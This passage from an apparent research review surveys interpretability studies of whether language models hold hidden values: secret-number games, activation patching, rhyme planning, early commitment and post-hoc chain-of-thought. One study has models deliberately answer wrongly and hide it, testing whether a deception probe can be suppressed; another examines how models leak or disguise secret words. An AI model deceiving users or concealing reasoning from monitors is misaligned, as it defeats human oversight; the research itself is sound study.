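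The next step is patching. Suppose the model's answers fit 7 in one conversation and 3 in another whose opening differs by a word. The researcher copies only the activations at the acknowledgement from the second conversation into the first, then asks the questions again.

| Question | Before the patch | If the model now uses a stored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it 7?" | Yes | No |
| "Is it 3?" | No | Yes |
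| "Is it above 5?" | Yes | No |
| "Is it odd?" | Yes | Yes |
| "What is twice your number?" | 14 | 6 |

The questions must differ in kind because a patch that only made the token "3" more likely could change the reply to "which number is it?" without affecting "is it above 5?". The question about odd numbers helps detect a patch that disturbs the model so much that all its answers flip. A patch from another conversation that also fits 7 should change nothing, and neither should a random change of the same size.

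In *SCIT*'s (2026) experiments on models that reason without writing tokens, replacing the cached values near the end of the reasoning could transfer a different answer, but replacing only the keys could not. A source that shared only the answer also worked much less well than one from exactly the right context. So if a patch between two differently worded games fails, the number may still be there in a form tied to its original wording. For this reason, the games' openings should be nearly identical. They should also have the same number of tokens, because keys depend on position.

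### Separating storage from recomputation

To tell a stored number from one that the model recomputes at every question, the researcher can also block attention, preventing the question and everything after it from reading chosen earlier positions. Blocking the acknowledgement removes a stored number but still lets the model recompute it. Blocking the opening message prevents recomputing but leaves a stored number in place, because the acknowledgement was processed with that message still readable. The question would have to restate the game, or the model might fail simply because it no longer knew what "it" referred to. Blocking the same number of unimportant positions would show how much damage the blocking itself does.

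Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran a well-controlled version of a related test. In each conversation, a model wrote six short passages about each of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then ran the model over this finished text again and, only during the turns about one zone, added a direction associated with pleasant or unpleasant states to its activations. They switched the edit off before asking which zone the model would continue in. Their measure was

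m = log p(edited zone) − log p(other zone),

which they computed once with the edited cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the same text without the edit. The text was identical, so any difference between the two values must have come from the cache. They found a robust effect in five of seven open models.

Rebuilding the cache would also be a useful check in the number game. After a patch from 7 to 3, rebuilding should restore 7. If the model still answers as though it had 3, the change has probably entered the text, for example because the model answered "no" to "is it above 5?" while the patch was in place.

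Berg and Kaiser also found that the same edit changed the model's predictions about what a third person would choose, even though that person had never been to either zone. So the cache seems to have held information about the zone rather than a record of the model's own experience there. Similarly, a patch in the number game could change the model's answers without showing that the model treats the patched content as its own secret. The patch might just make 3 a prominent number in the conversation. Asking about other numbers, such as how many apples are on a table, would help distinguish a secret number from a prominent one.

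| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| No number decodes at the acknowledgement, although the control works | A deferred choice or recomputation, unless the model stores chosen numbers in a form the decoder misses |
| A number decodes and predicts the answers, but patching changes nothing | The number is a by-product, or the model recomputes it |
| Patching changes the number the model names, but not its other answers | The patch makes one word more likely |
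| Patching makes 3 more probable in every answer, but separate copies still contradict each other | The acknowledgement stores a leaning, not a number |
| Blocking the opening message removes the number, and blocking the acknowledgement doesn't | Recomputation at each question |
| Patching shifts all the answers together, and blocking the acknowledgement removes the number | A silent commitment |

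Real results may well fall between these rows. A model could both store a number and recompute it. A patch would then make the two conflict, and some answers might follow 3 while others stayed with 7. Checking for the result in the fourth row requires output probabilities as well as single answers, because at temperature 0 a preference of more than 50% can look like a fixed number. The result in the last row would establish a commitment, though the text would still determine it.

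Nobody seems to have published a full run of this test. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) relied on the models' answers in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, the later version of their guessing-game paper, and Luo and colleagues asked the models to name their choice. The need for expensive hardware is unlikely to be the reason, since Huang and Liu ran their experiments on a laptop graphics card. Finding a model worth testing may be harder, because most of those in the published number games would fail at the first step. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model that scored 0.98 in the number game, is an obvious candidate if nearly all of its "yes" answers were to one number.

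## Can a model keep a value active while writing something else?

In the guessing game, a model that had silently chosen 7 would have to keep the number available while it wrote other things, such as "I have one" or "no". Researchers have tested this ability separately from choosing by giving the model something to hold. In the easier tests, models can represent a word while copying an unrelated sentence, and some can work out a short sum while doing so. The evidence that they can keep updating an unwritten value is much weaker.

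### Thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version of the prompt, Lindsey told the models not to think about the word. Both versions included an instruction to write only the sentence.

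Lindsey then measured how strongly the model represented the word at each token of the copied sentence. The measure uses a concept vector v for the word, built in much the same way as those in the sport experiment. If h is the activation at one copied token, the *cosine similarity* is

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (|h| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Vectors for other words served as a baseline.

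All nine models represented the word above the baseline when prompted to think about it, and most did so even when prompted not to. All nine represented it more strongly when prompted to think about it. This difference typically appeared in the later half of the layers and shrank towards the end, and it was typically larger in older and less capable models. The strength of the representation also varied from token to token, with no obvious pattern in where it peaked.

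A promise such as "If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded" worked about as well as an instruction. The statements "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced little or no difference, so the models weren't just responding to whether the word appeared in a positive or a negative phrase.

In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above the baseline at the final layer, which Lindsey interprets as an impulse to say the word. In Opus 4.1, the representation had faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the next token. Later positions could still use the representation from the middle layers, where it was strong.

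However, the word "aquariums" is in the prompt, so it isn't a hidden value, and the model may look it up again at each copied token. The measurements can't distinguish this from carrying the word forward from earlier tokens, but blocking attention to the instruction partway through the sentence might. The task also didn't require the model to use the word, so we can't tell whether it could have.

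### Repeating the test on open models

Independent researchers repeated the experiment on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. Every model represented the word above the baseline when prompted to, with no clear trend by size. Since even the smallest model did this, the researchers suspect a simple mechanism that Lindsey had also suggested, in which the instruction marks something as worth attending to and attention then produces the effect. They didn't trace the attention heads that would be responsible.

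They also used a stricter baseline, comparing the similarity at each layer with a 95% confidence band for unrelated words rather than with zero. After "don't think", the word's similarity was close to this baseline, though often slightly above it.

A separate replication on Gemma 3 27B added a third prompt that never mentioned the word. Telling the model not to think about the word had almost the same effect as not mentioning it. The apparent effect of telling the model to think about the word depended on the measure. In cosine similarity, it was smaller than the ordinary spread among unrelated words. The researcher then used a tool that describes an activation in words, and had a language model score from 0 to 100 how clearly each description referred to the target word. This part of the study covered eight words and 16 sentences.

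| Prompt | Average score over all tokens | Average of each run's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the word | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about the word | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Word not mentioned | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Unlike Lindsey, this researcher found a pattern in the peaks. Gemma represented the word most strongly at tokens such as "the" and "of", where that word could plausibly have come next. For example, "blood" could follow "They watched the" but not "They watched the sunset". The apparent background thought may therefore be partly a word that the model came close to writing.

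Gemma's mistakes are consistent with this. In 712 of 2,500 runs with the "think" prompt, it failed to copy the sentence exactly, usually because it worked the word in. It failed in only 4 of 2,500 runs with the "don't think" prompt. The analysis excluded the failed runs, which may well have had the strongest representations.

Instructions also seem to be much better at adding a concept than at removing one the model is using. In the 14-model study, researchers told Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to deliberately answer certain questions wrongly and hide this from the user. They ran a deception probe on the models' activations during the visible answers. Also telling the models to suppress the signal, or to treat deception as irrelevant, did not lower the probe's score.

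### Silent sums and counts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes harder versions of the copying test, some of which require the model to work out something not in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which ranks the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" and applied the lens at the token "ook" in the middle of "crookedly".

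When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying text, the lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. Words about concentrating, such as "imagine" and "thinking", also appeared. In the last layers, the lens switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was copying.

In another trial, the researchers told the model to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the lens showed "arithmetic" in early layers, then "nine", then "seven" in later layers. The calculation requires this order, and each step appears in a later layer than the last, as we would expect from the depth limit on silent updates.

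In the third task, the model had to count the characters in each line of a passage as it read. After a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty", along with nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43. The model's count, or at least the lens's reading of it, seems to have been approximate.

Seven and forty are hidden values, since neither number appears in the text. But the text fully determines them, because 3² − 2 has only one answer and the line has only one length. "Orange" is a little closer to a choice, because the prompt asked for citrus fruits in general. However, the model didn't have to settle on one fruit, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. "Orange" may be the word it associates most strongly with citrus.

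Across many trials, targets appeared in the lens about 0% of the time when the prompt gave no instruction about them, and a substantial share of the time when it told the model to think about them. This share tended to rise with model size. In the counting task, the wording of the instruction had a large effect on the results. For Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of the numbers that ranked first in the lens matched the true line length, depending on the phrasing.

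Gurnee and colleagues take the baseline of about zero to confirm that the prompt's context alone doesn't make the target appear in the lens. An appendix to their paper weakens this inference. The baseline prompts don't mention the target, and when the researchers mentioned it without any instruction, it appeared on most trials of the fruit and arithmetic tasks. Telling the model to focus on it added only a little. The model presumably worked out some of the sums just because it had read them.

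| Prompt | How often the target appeared in the fruit and arithmetic tasks |
|---|---|
| No mention of the target | Almost never |
| "X is irrelevant to this task" | Sometimes, but well below a bare mention |
| A bare mention of X | On most trials |
| "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as with a bare mention |
| "Concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more often than with a bare mention |

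The best evidence of control in these two tasks is therefore the drop when the prompt describes the target as irrelevant. Directly forbidding the target had little effect, much as people struggle not to think of a white bear when told not to.

This seems to conflict with the Gemma replication, where "don't think" left almost no trace. Part of the difference may come from how the studies count. Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial if the target ranked first at any layer and any position. A word with an independent 1% chance of ranking first at each of 100 such points would do so at least once in 63% of trials, even though its average presence was tiny. Counting only the highest-scoring token also raises Gemma's scores, from 1.2 to 10.3 after "don't think". But that is still far below the 91.4 after "think", so the models or the tools probably differ too.

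*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) controls for the effect of merely mentioning a word by comparing two instructions that both contain it. A model that processes images and text wrote "This is a photo of a" followed by the object in the picture, while the prompt told it either to imagine another object or not to think about it. Across layers 37 to 61, the activations were closer to the other object's direction when the model was told to imagine that object than when it was told not to think about it, for 95% to 99% of concepts. For an unrelated third object, the figure was 35% to 59%. The instruction therefore has an effect beyond that of mentioning the word, although the lens experiments suggest that this effect is sometimes small.

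Imagining something also doesn't seem to change how the model represents what it is reading. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model some JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. Across this and three similar tasks, the imagined property became much stronger in the lens. The reading from a probe for the actual property, which did not use the lens directions, stayed within about one standard deviation of its usual value. Real Python code, or a real example of the property in the other tasks, shifted that reading by three to six standard deviations.

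### Holding two things, and using one

The same researchers gave the model two things to hold while it copied. When these were citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. When they were citrus fruits and 3² − 2, they mostly appeared at different tokens. If one was present, the other was too only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. The answer to the calculation reached the lens's top five at some point in 95% of replies when the model had only the calculation to work on, and in 72% when it also had to think about fruit. Such competition could matter for a model that has to hold a secret number while answering questions.

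A variation on the line-counting task required the model to use the hidden value, which none of these copying tasks do. The researchers asked for the first letter of the line's length, spelled out, so the model had to work out a number and use it without writing it. For one passage it answered "F", and numbers appeared in the lens at many positions. When the researchers replaced the lens's directions for the forties with those for the sixties, the answer changed to "S". Across eleven passages, the model nearly always answered correctly, and the swap reliably changed its answers to match the new number.

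This is good evidence that a model can use a hidden number in a further calculation. It is weaker evidence that the model stored the number, because the swap covered every position and the passage remained in the context. The model could have obtained the number again when it needed to answer.

In the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicates some of the lens findings on an open-weight model. The exact copying results above come from Anthropic's models.

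### Updating a state that nobody writes down

A guessing game may also require a model to change a hidden value as the conversation continues. Researchers tested something similar with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, which read about 4,000 invented records of software sessions. In each session, three failed login attempts locked the account, logging out reset the count, and the user could write data only after logging in. These rules gave six possible states, including "one failure", "two failures" and "locked". The records listed the events but never named the current state.

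A linear probe on the model's activations identified the state 88.6% of the time. A guesser that saw only the transcript was right 76.9% of the time, and always guessing the most common state would have been right 20% of the time.

The 11.7-point gap over the transcript guesser shows at most that the activations contain information about the order of events. The guesser did worse because it used only the words and how often they occurred, so its score is a baseline for ignoring order. The state follows from the events by fixed rules, so a program that applied those rules to the transcript would be right every time.

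In sessions where only the order of events determines the state, the probe reached 80.8%, while no method that ignores order could exceed 60.4%. But the model could make this result possible without tracking the state. If "log in" came after "log out", the user is probably logged in, so information about the most recent event would often be enough. A fairer baseline would be a guesser that sees the last few events in order. The same procedure scored much lower on a model with random weights, so the information probably comes from something Qwen learned.

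The probe failed to make the one distinction that required counting. When it had to choose only between "two failures" and "locked" in the sessions where order mattered, it was right 50.8% of the time, close to chance. This isn't surprising for the first set of records, because the prompt didn't state the three-attempt rule and the third failure produced the same error message as the first two. But in a second set that began with the rules, the probe was still right only 56% of the time.

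The probe also became more likely to predict "locked" as more uneventful turns followed a failed attempt. It correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time immediately after the attempt, 34% after two to four uneventful turns and 10% after five to eight. Meanwhile, its accuracy for "locked" rose from 59% to as much as 96%. The researchers describe this as the model becoming more certain that the account is locked.

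A simpler explanation is that the probe learned how common each state is. A locked account stays locked, so long quiet stretches after a failure are probably more common in that state. A probe without information about the count could learn to predict "locked" after a long quiet stretch, which would produce exactly this pattern whatever the model represented. The researchers' own check supports this explanation. They trained two new probes on separate halves of the data, and the two agreed on only 34% of the cases the first probe got wrong. They conclude that the activations contained no wrong count for the probes to find.

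The model also only read the records, and nobody intervened on its activations. The study therefore doesn't establish that Qwen uses the state, or that it updates a state from event to event instead of recomputing it from the transcript. This is weak evidence for silent updating, and the result for the count of failures, which is the most relevant to a secret number, is negative for this one small model.

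### Secrets that affect the writing

Keeping a word in mind may also change what a model writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. They used 15 secret words, such as "violin", "entropy" and "bracket". A second copy of the same model then saw two stories written with different secret words in mind and had to say which one belonged to a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

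No story contained its secret word, but the subject often revealed it. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The researchers also tried a stronger instruction, to avoid any themes or images associated with the word.

| Model | Correct story picked, "don't reveal" | Correct story picked, "actively hide" | Exact word named within 20 guesses, "don't reveal" |
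|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

A score far below 50% also reveals the secret. GPT-5.4's score was 8.8%, so anyone who always picked the other story would be right 91.2% of the time. With the stronger instruction, most models wrote about something so unlike the secret that the avoidance became a clue. Opus, trying to hide "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed. But this avoidance made the exact word much harder to guess. The guessers named it in 2 of 210 attempts instead of 45.

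The moderate scores are less certain than they appear from the paper's significance tests. Each percentage comes from about 420 comparisons, but these pair the same 15 stories in every combination, so one unusual story affects 56 of them. GPT-5.4's 41.9% combines 100% for "entropy" with 0% for "bracket", which could easily be an accident of the chosen words. GPT-5.4 also scored below 50% with two other sets of words, though, which is some evidence against that. The high scores also held up, although those of Llama, DeepSeek and the two Claude models fell to between 60% and 70% when the researchers drew ordinary nouns at random.

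Leakage depended on how freely the model could write. Short jokes revealed nothing, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage in stories, while the 70-billion-parameter version reached 84%.

Holtzman and West suggest that a model has to attend to a word in order to avoid it, so the word can influence everything else it writes. As evidence, they report that when they told Llama 4 to focus on a decoy word instead, detection of the real secret fell to 51% and the decoy became detectable 71% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues found more direct evidence in a different task. They gave a model a sentence that implied France and asked for a country the sentence was *not* describing. When they removed the lens direction for "France" in a band of earlier layers, the model wrongly answered "France"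 about five times as often. It could still name France when asked which country the sentence described, so in those layers the representation mattered mainly for avoiding the word.

In the story experiment, every secret was in the prompt. Even in a version where each model picked its own 15 words, it listed them openly and then received them back as text. To test for a silent choice with the same method, a researcher could tell the model to choose a word without writing it. Once the model said it had chosen, the researcher could copy the conversation, then ask for the word in one copy and a story in the other. Asking for both in the same copy would be much less informative, because a model that had chosen nothing could write the story first and then name a word that suited it. If guessers could match stories to words across many differently worded openings, something must have influenced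 both copies, though it might only be a shared leaning towards one word.

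## Do models settle on an answer before they write it?

Models often settle on an answer before they write it, at least when the text already determines what the answer should be. A model may pick a rhyme before it starts the line, or lean towards "yes" before it writes out its reasons. But models usually settle on the answer only shortly before they write it, and some published measurements overstate how early this happens.

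### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line had to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after the first. The researchers had expected the model to write this line word by word without much forethought.

The researchers split the model's activations into *features*, components that each tend to correspond to one recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit".

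The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The edit changed the whole line, so the planned word seems to affect the words that come before it. The same kind of edit at other positions did not change the ending.

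*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as planning only if a representation causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this definition in simple cases. They have features for a word such as "accountant" that cause them to write "an" instead of "a" just before it, and removing the features changes the output. In couplets, the models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

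In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether open models store the rhyme at the line break as Haiku does. They gave models from three families a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. They then patched in one activation from a couplet with a different rhyme and counted how often the second line switched to the new rhyme.

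| Largest model tested | Can a probe find the rhyme at the line break? | Effect of patching the line break | Effect of patching the first line's last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | New rhyme in up to 63% of runs | Strong in early layers, then drops sharply around layer 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost none | Strong at every layer |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost none | Strong at every layer |

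Only Gemma-3-27B used the information it held at the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy information from the rhyme word to the line break. The Qwen and Llama models relied on the rhyme word itself throughout the second line. In terms of the guessing game, Gemma retrieves a stored value instead of going back to the text that determines it.

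The 63% comes from only five pairs of couplets, with 20 runs each, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The experiment also showed only that the patch switched the line to a new rhyme sound, so Gemma may store "-ight" at the line break and choose between "night" and "light" later.

*What's the plan?* reports that steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations, can change the rhyme in many models. This doesn't conflict with the table, because the effect of steering depends on the position where it is applied. Ma and Rui also tried steering. At the line break, it worked in Gemma-3-27B but had no effect in the other two models.

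### Leaning towards a verdict

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how early a model settles on an answer to a yes/no question while it writes out the steps. They mostly asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no".

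At each token before the verdict, they calculated

δ = log p(yes) − log p(no),

where p(yes) is the probability that the model would continue at once with a "yes" verdict, and p(no) is the same for "no". If these are the only two options, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−δ)), so a δ of 2 means about 88%.

The *onset* is the first token at which a program can read the verdict from the reply. The *commitment time* is the earliest token before the onset at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which the preference never switches. The *lead* is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the onset. If the onset is token 43 and the commitment time is token 26, the lead is 17.

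δ measures the model's preference if it had to give its verdict immediately. If a researcher instead stops the model halfway through its reply and lets it continue at temperature 0 (a *greedy rollout*), it will reach the same verdict every time, because it must write the same remaining text even if it had worked out nothing when it was stopped. A researcher could easily mistake this repetition for evidence that the model had already decided.

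| Task | Average onset (tokens) | Average lead | Average lead in a stricter repeat | How often the first strong preference matched the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52% |
| The same, with a reworded prompt | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52% |
| The same, answering "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Is a + b greater than c + d? | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95% |

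The lead was positive in every condition, and Zhang and colleagues also found positive leads in three other small models. In the stricter repeat, they used templates that the program could read without error in every condition. The leads were shorter in this repeat, which they take as a warning against treating any particular number of tokens as a property of the model.

The leads for the even/odd task are also less impressive than they look, because the model had already written "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict. A human reader would know the answer from that line, although the program did not count it as visible. The last digit of the total reveals the answer even earlier. That digit comes roughly ten tokens before the verdict, and the median lead in the first condition was 10, so in many runs the model may have settled its preference only once it had written the total.

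The average is higher than the median partly because of how commitment time is measured. In the even/odd tasks, the model strongly preferred one answer almost from its first token, but this preference matched the final answer only about half the time. A model that starts every run leaning towards "yes" will match its final answer by chance in about half of them. If the preference doesn't switch during such a run, the run counts as having a very long lead, even though the model had not yet worked anything out.

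The comparison task provides better evidence. The first strong preference appeared within about a token of the start, before the model had written any sums, and it matched the final answer in 95% of runs. If both answers were reasonably common, the model must have had a good estimate of the comparison from the prompt alone. In eight of the 64 runs, the model settled on a wrong answer before the verdict, so δ tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

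Even a stable δ doesn't show that the model had already represented an answer. To calculate p(yes), the researchers add the words of the verdict to the text, and the model processes those words too. It might work out its preference only when it reaches "Verdict:", just as a player who hasn't chosen a number can still name one when asked in a fork. However, Zhang and colleagues found that a linear probe on the model's current activation could predict δ, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 on the even/odd tasks, so the relevant information seems to be there before the words are added. The correlation fell to about 0.4 when they trained the probe on the other versions and tested it on the reworded prompt.

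Steering had little effect. At the highest strength tested, it moved δ in the intended direction in 68% of cases, but by only 0.115 on average, compared with a typical distance from a tie of about 2.6. It changed the preferred answer in 1.6% of cases and changed none of the model's written verdicts.

### Answers before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether models already have an answer when they start writing out their reasoning. Five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe read the activation at the final colon.

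To build the probe, the researchers averaged the activations for prompts that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference. They report its accuracy as an *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They also replaced the written reasoning with "..." or with a version edited to imply the wrong answer, and counted how often a correct answer changed.

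| Task | AUC before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning, in points | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | −10 to +12 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | −1 to +3 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | +7 to +11 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
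| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0 to +24 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

For anachronisms and social behaviour, the answer was nearly always readable before the model wrote any reasoning. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7, so the model's reasoning could have led to different answers from the same prompt, but the high AUCs suggest that it rarely did.

The probe also seems to track the model's own answer, not just the correct one. The smallest Qwen model was right about anachronisms only 67% of the time when it reasoned, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that detected only the correct answer would do much worse, unless most of the model's errors were replies that the software could not parse.

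The second-last column shows only that a model can answer without reasoning, though Cox and colleagues treat it as direct evidence that models form their answers before reasoning. The model could still work out the answer after the dots, when it reaches "the best answer is". Results from Qwen 2.5 3B suggest that this happens. On logical deduction, the probe found little sign of the model's answer at the colon (AUC 0.69), but removing the reasoning changed none of the 50 answers tested.

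Misleading reasoning often changed the answer, even on the anachronism task, where the probes were almost perfectly accurate. So a settled answer can easily change when later text points to a different one. This matters for a guessing game, because the player's questions keep adding new numbers to the text.

The researchers tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer by adding it to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote its reply. This often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than an equally large random direction for every model and task. The random direction also had a noticeable effect, with reversals generally levelling off around 50%, as we would expect if a strong push damaged the model so much that it guessed. The gap between the two directions was largest in the two biggest models.

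After one such edit, a model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. Cox and colleagues argue that coherent inventions of this kind show that the model's reasoning is intact and is being used to justify a changed answer. Their data give this limited support. In a random sample of 200 reversed answers, another model classified the reasoning behind 47 as this kind of invention, and the reasoning behind 108 as making a false statement *and* reaching a conclusion that didn't follow. The larger group looks more like damaged reasoning, though stronger edits produced more of these cases.

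The edit was also applied to every token of the reply, including the answer itself, so it may have pushed the model towards the word "yes" at the end without changing any earlier decision. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have edited the mechanism by which a model settles on an answer early.

Their results for GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, were weaker. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering hardly changed the answers on any task. They suggest that such models determine more of their answer while writing out their reasoning.

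### Answers that form during the writing

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with arithmetic. They gave nine open models (3 to 34 billion parameters) problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out each step, ending with "B = 5", "A = 1 + 5" and "A = 6", and were almost always correct. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every token and layer.

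Before the models began writing their steps, the best probes identified the final answer, A, in only 18% to 26% of problems. For five of the nine models, the score was the same 17.8%, which is probably what a probe would get by always naming the most common answer. The best probes identified the intermediate value B, which takes only one addition, in 29% to 67% of problems. Once the models were writing, the best probes identified each value in at least 93% of problems.

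That last figure includes positions where the model had already written the number, so the timing is more informative. Across five types of problem, probes for Qwen2.5-7B first passed 90% accuracy for each calculated value in the step that stated it (B in "B = 5" and A in "A = 6"). The model therefore had each value at most a few tokens before writing it.

Kudo and colleagues then replaced activations with those from a problem with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time. Replacing activations in the written steps could change the final answer, while replacing those in the problem statement had little effect. They conclude that the written reasoning faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer. This test supports that conclusion less strongly than the probes do. The researchers left the written steps in place, so the text still contained "A = 1 + 5" and the model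 only had to add two digits. It had little need for anything it had worked out earlier.

The two studies mostly disagree because they use different tasks. As Kudo and colleagues point out, a model can judge a statement about sport or spot an iPhone in a wartime scene from what it already knows. The arithmetic and logical deduction tasks both need several steps that depend on each other, and Cox and colleagues' probes did worst on logical deduction. So a model seems to settle on an answer early when it can reach that answer without intermediate steps.

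This explanation doesn't fit the results on logical deduction. Written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task by 24 points, the largest gain of any model. If reasoning helps because the answer forms during it, the probe should have done especially poorly on this model, but its AUC of 0.88 was the highest for the task. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning and had the lowest AUC, 0.69.

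### Following one of two documents

Most questions in the studies above have a correct answer. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) used questions for which the text supports two answers. They gave two small models, Qwen 0.8B and Gemma 3 1B, pairs of documents that contradict each other, for example on whether Ireland became independent in 1922 or 1985. They then looked for a direction in each model's activations that showed which document it would follow.

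The direction separated the two choices almost perfectly on new questions, with AUCs of 0.994 for Qwen and 0.980 for Gemma. When the researchers swapped the order of the documents, the direction still tracked the one the model used, so it wasn't simply detecting which document came first or which was true.

They then steered Qwen along this direction on 200 prompts. Without steering, Qwen followed the second document on 51.5% of the prompts. Steering one way raised this to 74.7% of the prompts with a clear answer, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Steering along a random direction left it between 51% and 52.3%. In Gemma, steering changed the chosen document in only 28 of 960 trials, compared with 2 for a random direction. But 27 of those 28 changes went the intended way.

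The timing doesn't support the title's suggestion that the models decide well before they answer. The direction worked best at the answer's tokens, averaged over the whole answer for Qwen and read from the last token for Gemma. In Qwen, probes at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the reply were much weaker. The written answer mainly hides the conflict between documents, so a user who sees "1985" can't tell that another document gave a different year.

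The study did find that, before it replies, the model partly settles whether to mention the conflict. In Qwen, this was most readable just before the reply began, though the AUC was only 0.77. Assefa and Cho also steered the model in 109 cases where it had not mentioned the conflict despite an instruction to describe it. Steering made it mention the conflict in up to 46 of them.

### Does training teach a model to store things for later?

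When a model already represents a rhyme at the line break, training may have taught it to prepare for the end of the line. Or the model may represent the rhyme because it helps predict the next word, and it happens to be useful later in the line too. In 2024, Wu, Morris and Levine called the first explanation *pre-caching* and the second *breadcrumbs*.

Next-token training allows both. It adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty over all positions. Because later positions read earlier ones, a poor prediction at the end of a line can also change what the model learns to compute at the start. If L(t) is the penalty at position t and w(s) stands for the weights as the model uses them at position s, the total penalty L changes with the weights as

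dL/dw = Σ(s) Σ(t ≥ s) ∂L(t)/∂w(s).

The terms with t = s reward computation that helps to predict the next token. The terms with t > s reward computation at position s that helps with prediction at a later position t. Wu and colleagues trained models without the t > s terms and compared them with normally trained models. On an artificial task that rewarded storing information early, normal training clearly produced pre-caching. On ordinary text, the breadcrumbs explanation fitted the results better, although pre-caching increased with model size.

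More recent experiments provide evidence about what models store, but not why they store it. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. In couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average, the probes at the line break did far better. So models don't seem to store distant words routinely, but they can when the form of the text makes a later word predictable.

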